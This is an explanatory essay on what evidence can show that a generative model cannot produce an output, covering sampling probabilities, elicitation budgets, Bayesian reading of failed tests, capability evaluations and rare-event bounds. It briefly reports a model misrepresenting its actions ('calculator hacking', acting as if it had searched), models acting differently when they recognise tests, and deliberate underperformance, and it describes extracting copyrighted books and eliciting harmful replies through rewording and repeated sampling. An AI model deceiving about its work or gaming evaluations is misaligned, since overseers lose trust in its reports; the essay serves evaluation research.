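# What Evidence Could Establish That a Generative Model Cannot Produce Something

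## What it means to say that a model cannot produce something

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video patterned on its training data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of language. People who build these programs, regulate them or go to court over them often need to establish that a model cannot produce something. A developer wants to know, before releasing a model, that it cannot write working attack code. A privacy authority asks whether a chatbot can give out somebody's home address, and a judge asks whether it can recite a novel. An *inability claim* is the claim that a given model or system cannot produce a given kind of output under stated conditions.

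Claims that a model cannot produce something already matter in safety decisions and copyright suits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In copyright, a lack of evidence has instead helped developers. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two American suits in which the judges remarked that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works.

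### From prompt to output

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are called *weights*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further, which is called *fine-tuning* and usually involves a small dataset. The input a user gives the model is called the *prompt*.

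Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through what happens next. Software cuts the prompt into *tokens* (words, parts of words, punctuation marks, spaces) from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The network converts the tokens into lists of numbers and transforms these layer by layer. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*, and they change with every prompt, while the weights do not. From the last list the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

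P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose.

Hydari and Iqbal's example is a customer-service program with only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. If their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, softmax at a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The program draws one token at random with those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, then adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text to get the next token. The chance of a denial rises from 1.9% to 7.9% at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5. The operator can also turn off the randomness and always take the highest-scoring token.

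Many image generators instead start from a grid of random noise and remove the noise over a series of steps, guided by the prompt. The starting noise differs from run to run, so one prompt can lead to many images, much as one prompt can lead to many texts.

### Why almost no text is strictly impossible

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and a product of positive numbers is positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash* that an unaltered softmax gives a positive probability to every finite completion that the generation rules allow. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) extends this to strings of tokens that split words in ways the model's own tokenizer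 never would.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains mathematically why softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Softmax probabilities maximise the expected score plus the entropy, which is a bonus for spreading probability across tokens. The slope of that bonus grows without limit as any one probability approaches zero, so the best solution always gives every token some probability. Under plain sampling, the opening page of any novel, including one nobody has written yet, is therefore a possible reply to "hello". Some other sampling rules give certain tokens a probability of exactly zero.

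This is a very weak sense of "possible". Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of just 20 tokens. If every token in a 100-token passage has a probability of 1.9%, as in the denial above, the chance of getting the whole passage in one attempt is about 1 in 10¹⁷², and no practical amount of sampling would produce it. If the model has memorised the passage and gives each token a probability of 99%, the chance is 37%. Both passages have a probability above zero, but to a court or a privacy authority the two cases are very different.

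Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make the same point with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any text that a real language model writes. They conclude that it nevertheless has hardly any abilities, which seems right. If "can produce" meant only "has a nonzero probability of producing", UNIFORM could produce any text, and every claim that an ordinary language model cannot produce something under plain sampling would be false.

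### What a model can reach in practice

"Cannot" therefore has to mean something narrower, and the obvious fix is to set a probability threshold. Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible to a model if, under stated sampling settings, the probability of a correct answer is above some small positive number ε. Whether a test reveals such an answer depends on how many attempts the testers make. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, their base model answered 12% correctly in one attempt, and a version further trained with rewards for correct answers answered 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both reached 100%. Which model does better can also depend on the number of attempts. On a task that involved counting legs, the further-trained model led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024.

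Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the general idea a name. A model's *accessible support* is the set of behaviours that it can practically produce within finite budgets of sampling, search and training. They picture it as a landscape:

- Behaviours in *basins* are probable enough that ordinary sampling produces them steadily.
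- Behaviours in *tails* are rare in a single attempt but turn up when somebody takes many samples and picks out the good ones.
- Behaviours behind *barriers* need a run of improbable intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or work with several tools, and ordinary sampling rarely gets through the whole run.

The difference between a tail and a barrier matters a lot for testing. If a piece of attack code takes eight steps in a row, and the model gets each step right one time in ten, a complete attempt will succeed about once in 100 million tries. If a program checks each step and has the model redo only the step that failed, the expected number of tries falls to about 80, each at a single step. Software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts is called *scaffolding*, and it can make a behaviour achievable without changing the model's weights.

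Li and Liu also describe an unsupported region, where the base model gives the behaviour zero probability. They treat this as a limiting case, because an unmasked softmax gives every output some probability. They add that new data, a different architecture or stronger training can move the region's boundary, so an unsupported behaviour may later become possible. They don't claim that there is one correct way to measure accessible support. It depends on the model, the sampling method, the way outputs are judged and the budget, so the statement "this is outside the model's accessible support" leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it.

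### A string, a kind of content, a capability

People say "the model cannot produce it" about quite different sorts of "it".

The simplest thing a model might be unable to produce is an exact string, such as a phone number or a paragraph from a book. A computer can check for the string in an output by comparing characters, and anyone with the model's weights can compute its probability after a given prompt, token by token.

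A kind of content covers many possible outputs. Countless programs could break into the same computer, and countless sentences could reveal the same secret, so a model that never outputs one particular sentence may still produce its content in other words. Each of these outputs may be extremely improbable while their total probability is large. Someone also has to decide which outputs belong to the kind, and some are borderline.

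A capability, by contrast, concerns success across a range of tasks, so a single output may be little evidence of it. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's "57" is correct but is no evidence that it can do arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin adopt a conditional account from a long philosophical debate about human abilities. Put crudely, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model "tries" to add, in their sense, if aiming at the sum is the best explanation of its output. The scare quotes are theirs, and they are making no claim about the model's intentions.

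They propose a behavioural test. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, such as from 23 to 24, and stay the same when the change does not matter, such as from "what is 23 + 34" to "what is the sum of 23 and 34". A model fails the test if it answers "57" only because it was instructed to, since it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. They do not think the test settles every case. In translation, for example, almost any change to the wording matters to the task, and for some questions it may be necessary to look inside the model.

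The analysis is useful for inability claims mainly because it separates failures from non-attempts. A chatbot that declines to write malware has not attempted the task, so its refusal is no evidence about whether it could succeed. Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards such outputs before counting successes. They argue that the usual training from human feedback mostly makes harmful attempts rarer rather than changing how often those attempts succeed.

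There are two difficulties. The first is that refusal training could be so perfect that no prompt would get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and point to an amendment that requires some action leading to the result to be practically available to the model. The second difficulty is the word "reliably". A model that writes a working exploit once in a thousand attempts does not write exploits reliably, but an attacker who can run it a thousand times and test the results will probably get one. Harding and Sharadin note in passing that the threshold for reliability should depend on the capability, and that a single success may be a concern for some harmful outputs. For claims about danger, it seems cleaner to drop "reliably" and state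 a probability.

### The model and the system around it

Harding and Sharadin define a language model as the function from tokens to scores that its architecture and weights determine. Everything else in a test belongs to the *background conditions*: the tokenizer, the temperature, the sampling rule, hidden instructions that the developer places before the user's message, filters on inputs and outputs, and the wording of the prompt. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. Some boundary is still necessary, because a model and the product that contains it can differ in what they can produce.

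Their example is a perfect filter, which blocks a harmful output every time. The system of model plus filter lacks the ability to produce that output, but the model inside it still has the ability, masked by the filter. For a service that runs only on the developer's own computers, the claim about the system may be what matters. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model without the filter, so only the claim about the bare model is useful. A developer can also change the weights themselves, by training the model to refuse or, going further, by *unlearning*, which alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. A user who types a prompt and doesn't get the output cannot tell whether the cause was a filter, a trained refusal, successful unlearning or knowledge the model never had.

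On Harding and Sharadin's account, a fine-tuned model is strictly a new model, so its success does not count as the original's. They allow, however, that if fine-tuning brings out a behaviour with very little computation, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest using the amount of computation to measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

### A schema for inability claims

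Putting these pieces together, a complete inability claim has five blanks:

**For system S, no input in class X, within elicitation budget B, yields an output in set Y with probability above p.**

*Elicitation* is any effort to bring out what a model can do, by prompts, tools, repeated attempts or training. The *elicitation budget* is the samples, computing, data and expertise that the claim allows for that effort. Because the probability p refers to a single run, it is easy to set too high. With p at one in a million, a claim is still consistent with an input that has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a million runs.

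Here is the schema with three claims filled in. The values are made up, but each row shows a choice somebody has to make.

| | Attack code | A private address | A book chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S (system) | The bare model, with scaffolding that runs and tests code | A public chatbot with web search switched off | A public chatbot, including its filters |
| X (inputs) | Any prompt that does not contain the exploit | Any prompt that does not contain the address | Any prompt with at most two sentences from the book |
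| B (budget) | Five security specialists for four weeks, fine-tuning allowed | 10,000 prompts, no fine-tuning | $1,000 of queries, no fine-tuning |
| Y (outputs) | Programs that break into a specified test machine | Texts that give the street and number where a named person lives | Texts that reproduce at least 90% of the chapter almost word for word |
| p (per run) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

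Every column restricts X to exclude trivial successes, such as a user pasting the chapter into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. S needs the most care for the address because, with web search on, the chatbot might find the address on a public page, which would not be evidence of what the weights contain.

The value of p for the address comes from the chance of guessing it correctly. If the person is known to live in a town of 5,000 homes, a model that knows only the street plan will guess the right address about once in 5,000 runs, and no developer could honestly promise a lower rate. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would produce about two correct addresses by luck.

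In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial systems and measured how much of the book came out nearly word for word, counting only long unbroken passages. They got 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The GPT-4.1 result is consistent with the claim "GPT-4.1 cannot output this novel" if Y is the whole book, but is strong evidence against it if Y is any long passage. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments yielded no more than 10% of the text. They do not claim to have extracted as much as possible from any of the systems, so the 4.0% is only a lower bound on what GPT-4.1 could output.

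### Why one success counts for more than one failure

An inability claim covers every input in X and every effort within B. A single input refutes it by yielding outputs in Y more often than the claim allows. A failed attempt shows only that one input did not produce an output in Y on one run, and X may contain more inputs than anyone could try.

Since the claim allows a probability up to p, one success is not quite a refutation in strict logic. The model may have been lucky, like the one that guesses street addresses. But a success can be repeated. If a prompt has once produced the right address, the tester can run the same prompt 20 more times. Were the claim true, with p at 1 in 5,000, two or more further hits would occur less than once in 100,000 such tests. There is no matching procedure for a failure, because running a failed prompt again says nothing about the prompts that nobody has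 tried. (For a capability the tester must also vary the task, or a memorised answer will pass for a skill.)

Ahmed and colleagues' counts show how much a finding can depend on when testers stop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued the book after 258 variations of the opening request, while GPT-4.1 took 5,179. A team that stopped at 5,000 would have recorded only failures for GPT-4.1 and might well have reported that it could not be made to continue the book.

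In 2020, the essayist Gwern Branwen stated this asymmetry as a maxim, in reply to people who had published examples of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 failing. The short version, in *Epigrams*, is that sampling "can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

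## What a failed test shows

The more likely a capable model is to pass a test, the more strongly a failure suggests that the tested model lacks the capability. Suppose a team thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot write a certain exploit, and the model then fails their test. If a capable model would pass this test 90% of the time, the failure lowers the probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 9%. If a capable model would pass only 20% of the time, the failure lowers that probability only to about 44%.

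Both figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let π be the probability of the capability before the test and s the chance that a capable model passes, and assume that an incapable model always fails. Then:

P(capable | failed) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

With π = 0.5, this gives 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09 for s = 0.9 and 0.40/0.90 ≈ 0.44 for s = 0.2. If an incapable model sometimes passes by luck, as on a multiple-choice test, a failure is slightly weaker evidence that the model is incapable. How low the final probability has to be depends on the stakes.

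How much repeating a weak test helps depends on why a capable model might fail it. If a capable model has an independent 20% chance of passing each attempt, ten failures in a row lower the probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 10%. But the 20% may instead reflect the team's doubts about its own set-up. The team may see a 20% chance that the set-up lets a capable model pass every time and an 80% chance that it lacks something any model would need to pass. In that case, failures after the first add no evidence, and the probability is still 44% after ten.

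The failures themselves don't reveal s, and testers tend to overestimate it. *Under-elicitation* is a test result below what the model can do, because the testers did not draw the ability out. The ordinary causes are dull ones: a badly worded prompt, missing tools, too few attempts, a limit on the length of the output, a refusal, an answer in the wrong format. (A model may also underperform deliberately, which calls for other methods.)

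### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists approach this problem with a distinction between performance and competence that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt it to language models. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and *competence* is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while one who is competent may panic and do badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models nearly always use the distinction to discount successes rather than to excuse failures.

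An earlier study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the task. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

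A model can also fail a test because of the answer format, even when it has the ability being tested. It may answer wrongly when asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence, yet still assign the grammatical one a higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings, and its performance in its replies to prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to tests of whether a model can track another person's mistaken belief. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may fail to answer in the required format, yet still assign the right ending a higher probability than the other options.

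The amount of computation a model can use during the test also matters. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the tester allows before it answers. It had to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

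A good objection to all this is that if any failure can be blamed on bad conditions, no test could ever refute a claim of competence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many cognitive scientists doubt there is an absolute gap between competence and performance even in people. It is also often unclear which demands are incidental to a task. When models did badly on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, one group of researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

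Most of this disagreement no longer matters for an inability claim that specifies an elicitation budget, including which tools the model may use. Someone worried about misuse doesn't need to settle whether counting is part of analogy, but the test has to include a Python interpreter if potential misusers could give the model one.

### Failures that later tests reversed

In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis list 157 tests that a colleague ran for them in August 2020. Each test gave GPT-3 the start of a brief story to continue. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had first tried the stories on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and discarded the ones it handled well, so the list was deliberately weighted towards failures.

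The individual failures are also unreliable. The colleague ran most of the stories twice, once at temperature 0 and once at a more random setting. In one story, somebody absentmindedly pours bleach into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation at temperature 0, the drinker ended up in hospital, but at the more random setting the drinker took a big gulp and found that it tasted fine. Of the first 21 stories that ran at both settings, 13 got different verdicts, and temperature 0 did better in 12 of those. Someone who saw only the results from the more random setting would have recorded many more failures.

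Branwen and other users of GPT-3 blamed such failures on bad prompts and bad sampling settings, and argued that the test should be whether any prompt works. That standard is too generous, because someone who tries enough prompts can get a short answer by luck, as with the street address. Some of the failures Marcus and Davis reported also persisted after the sampling setting was changed. For example, when given a story about someone who adds grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 still wrote at temperature 0 that the drinker died.

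The same thing happened in computer security in 2024, with better measurements. Meta's test suite *CyberSecEval 2* includes small, randomly generated programs with a planted flaw that the model has to exploit. The test software also generates an input that triggers each flaw, so a solution always exists, but a capable model might still not find it under the test's harsh conditions. The model saw the source code and had to reply with only the finished attack string in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 0.05 out of 1 on *buffer overflows*, where an over-long input spills into neighbouring memory. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

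Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, reran the tests with a framework called Naptime. It let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and inspect the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt per task and 1.00 with ten. In Meta's original format, 20 attempts raised its score only from 0.02 (Google's figure for a single attempt) to 0.20, all from partial solutions. The model could solve every task with proper tools, but it had not fully solved any of them in 20 tries without those tools. In Bayes' rule, s was about zero, so a failure to solve a task barely changed the odds.

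The original prompt contained no instruction to exploit a flaw in the program's handling of memory. When Glazunov and Brand added a single sentence with that instruction, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts.

Better elicitation can also inflate a score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 under Naptime on Meta's harder memory tests, but many of the test programs crashed on any character that was not a letter or digit, which allowed an easy, unintended solution. With that shortcut removed, the score fell to 0.55. Glazunov and Brand thought models still had to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. Meta's practical conclusion may therefore have been about right for 2024, although the test scores were poor evidence for it.

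The third case comes from *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, the flag. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such tasks at high-school level. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 tasks it tried, and the benchmark's creators had reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used well-known techniques to solve 81 of 85, or 95%. Their best system wrote out its reasoning before each command and made a plan partway through.

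Both teams excluded some unusable tasks from the 100, but they tested different models, so the usual comparison of 29% with 95% is a poor measure of elicitation alone. Turtayev and colleagues' results with OpenAI's GPT-4o are a cleaner measure because they compare several set-ups using the same model and the same 85 tasks.

| Set-up | Tasks solved (of 85) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, original set-up, one attempt | 26 |
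| GPT-4o, original set-up, ten attempts | 43 |
| GPT-4o, improved set-up, five attempts | 79 |
| Best system (as above, but OpenAI's o1-preview makes the plan) | 81 |
| Best system with 10 turns per task instead of 30 | 77 |
| Best system without the extra software tools | 78 |
| Best system without enforced output format | 73 |

GPT-4o could solve at least 79 of these tasks but solved only 26 in one attempt with the original set-up, so s for a task within its reach was at most a third. One failure in that set-up would lower a 50% prior that a task was within reach only to about 40%. Some points were lost because the agents had only ten turns and often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Memorisation may account for part of the success. The agent still got nine flags right when told to submit them without doing the tasks, though seven of those were for easy tasks. Turtayev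 and colleagues suspect that part of the benchmark was in the training data but think the improvement is real.

Refusals can lower test scores further as models become safer. The models in Meta's first test suite complied with 52% of requests for help with cyberattacks, while the newer group in *CyberSecEval 2* complied with only 28%. Meta's researchers attribute the drop to safety training. A benchmark that counts refusals as failures would record the same change as a loss of skill.

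All three cases are out of date. Current models easily handle everyday stories like the ones about juice, and the strongest find many flaws in real software. InterCode-CTF has become a test for much weaker systems. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it on small models that people can run on their own hardware.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

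The best-known recent argument over failed tests began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between pegs, one at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size, around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy fell to nearly zero across all 25 samples per puzzle. Near that size the models also wrote less working, though they were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limits on reasoning.

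Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's strongest point concerned another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. Apple's researchers had scored the models as failing the puzzle with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, but that version has no solution. Since no model could have passed, those failures provide no evidence about what the models can do.

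Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi failures came from the length of the answer. When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits to running too few trials for proper statistics. But a hard limit on length cannot be the whole explanation. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the 64,000-token limit would be enough for twelve disks. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before the limit and suggests that the models cut long answers short even when they have room to continue. At least one user had captured an output that broke off with a remark to that effect.

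Later experiments suggest that unsolvable puzzles explain the River Crossing failures, but that answer length does not fully explain the Tower of Hanoi failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of River Crossing, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes up to 200 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of it working in dialogue did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested three other models on the Tower of Hanoi and found no truncated answers, which also counts against the length explanation.

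Apple's researchers also put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. Lawsen's program does not address this result. Writing a program for a textbook puzzle is a different ability from executing a thousand moves without a mistake, where even a small error rate adds up quickly. A ten-disk solution runs to about 10,000 tokens. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time will produce a perfect list in 37% of attempts, while at 99.9% it will almost never do so. Lawsen mentions this calculation but objects that it does not account for a model's ability to adapt.

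The Apple experiments seem to have supported a narrow claim of inability, about particular models of early 2025 writing out long solutions move by move, but they did not support the broad one. By November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* had reported that a system called MAKER used language models to complete the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake.

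### When a human trial finds no difference

Some inability claims are about what people can do with a model's help, such as whether a novice could make a virus. The natural test is a randomised trial, where the equivalent of a failed test is a *null result*, meaning no statistically significant difference between the people who had the model and those who did not.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory with almost no guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group allowed to use only the internet, and 77 to a group also allowed to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The main outcome was success at all three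 core steps of a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times, from 6.6% to about 17%.

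The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and this is the value of s. Suppose the trial gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and someone initially thinks the models are equally likely to double the odds or to do nothing. After learning only that the trial found "no significant difference", that person should put the probability of a doubling at 40%. The counts themselves, which show slightly lower completion with the models, reduce it to roughly 30%.

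A demonstrated bound is a much stronger finding. To establish one, researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it. If only a tripling of the completion rate mattered, this trial would rule it out at the 95% level, because the whole interval lies below 3. The trial would not rule out an increase by half. By a rough calculation, doing so at these completion rates would take about 660 people in each group, even if the two rates came out equal.

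Other results from the same trial lean towards a modest benefit. Of the participants with the models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without. The group with the models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62.

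Under-elicitation is a problem here too, because the novices did the prompting. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A real novice might do no better, so the test is fair for a claim about unaided novices, but it is a poor guide to what a more skilled user could get from the same models. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

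## What random sampling can bound and where it gives out

To bound how often a model produces some output, a tester can draw prompts at random, run the model once on each and count the runs that produce it. If none of 3,000 runs do, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.1%, but it may still be above zero.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single run, on a randomly drawn prompt, yields the output. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

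(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. At that rate, a model used a billion times would produce the output a million times. To lower the bound to one expected occurrence in a billion uses, the tester would need three billion clean runs, three times the number of uses in deployment.

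A Bayesian calculation gives a similar result. Suppose we start by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean runs, this probability is about 50% for the next 3,000 and 0.3% for the next million. Good reasons to expect a low rate would justify more confidence, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test.

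The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every bad output. If the tester misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and in practice the correction can be much larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found no new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Their bound on the rate of each kind is therefore about 20/n, or 0.003%, which still permits some 29,000 occurrences of each kind in a billion replies.

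There is little evidence that the audit would detect even that much. It would have caught one earlier misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

### The bound covers only what the tester sampled

Under the schema, an inability claim is true only if *no* input in class X yields the output with probability above p. If the output never appears in a random sample of prompts, that supports only a weaker claim about its average probability over the distribution the prompts were drawn from.

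OpenAI's researchers tried to match that distribution with a method they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4 this predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The rate in actual use was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. The error came mostly from differences between the software that generated the test replies and the software that served real users, rather than from the prompts. Williams and colleagues estimate that without such mismatches their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So the sample has to match the deployment in its background conditions as well as its prompts. Their sample also left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and programmers' direct access to the model, so the results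 do not cover those uses.

Hand-written tests are usually much less like real use. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked to sort records of GPT-5.2's behaviour into tests and real use, labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, passing these tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

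Rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful reply, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt at trickery. The small model Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 0.02% chance of giving a harmful reply when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 45% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". A tester who sampled only the first wording thousands of times would have got a precise bound for that wording but missed the much higher risk from the second.

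No test can cover every possible wording of a prompt. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁵⁰, though most are gibberish that no ordinary user would type. Even if a tester sampled uniformly from all of them and showed that fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ produced the output, as many as 10³⁵⁰ prompts that produce it could remain. An attacker needs only one and can search for it deliberately, so a bound on how often random prompts produce the output does not limit what the attacker will find. For the same reason, random sampling is almost certain to miss a hidden trigger phrase.

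Running each prompt only once also misses what a persistent user could get by repeating it. Angell and colleagues tested five small safety-trained models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. With randomness off and one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

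Some of that increase may come from errors by the software judge that labelled the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would, on average, mark 63% of entirely safe requests as having produced something harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A test for very rare outputs needs a judge that makes errors even less often than those outputs occur.

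### How long a failure-free test must run

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Safety requirements for flight-control software allow a failure probability of around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per flight. Confirming a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by simply running the software would take three billion hours without a failure under the rule of three, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Ten thousand copies running at once would need 34 years.

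In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a slightly stricter case, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average, about 1.14 million years, before first failing. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

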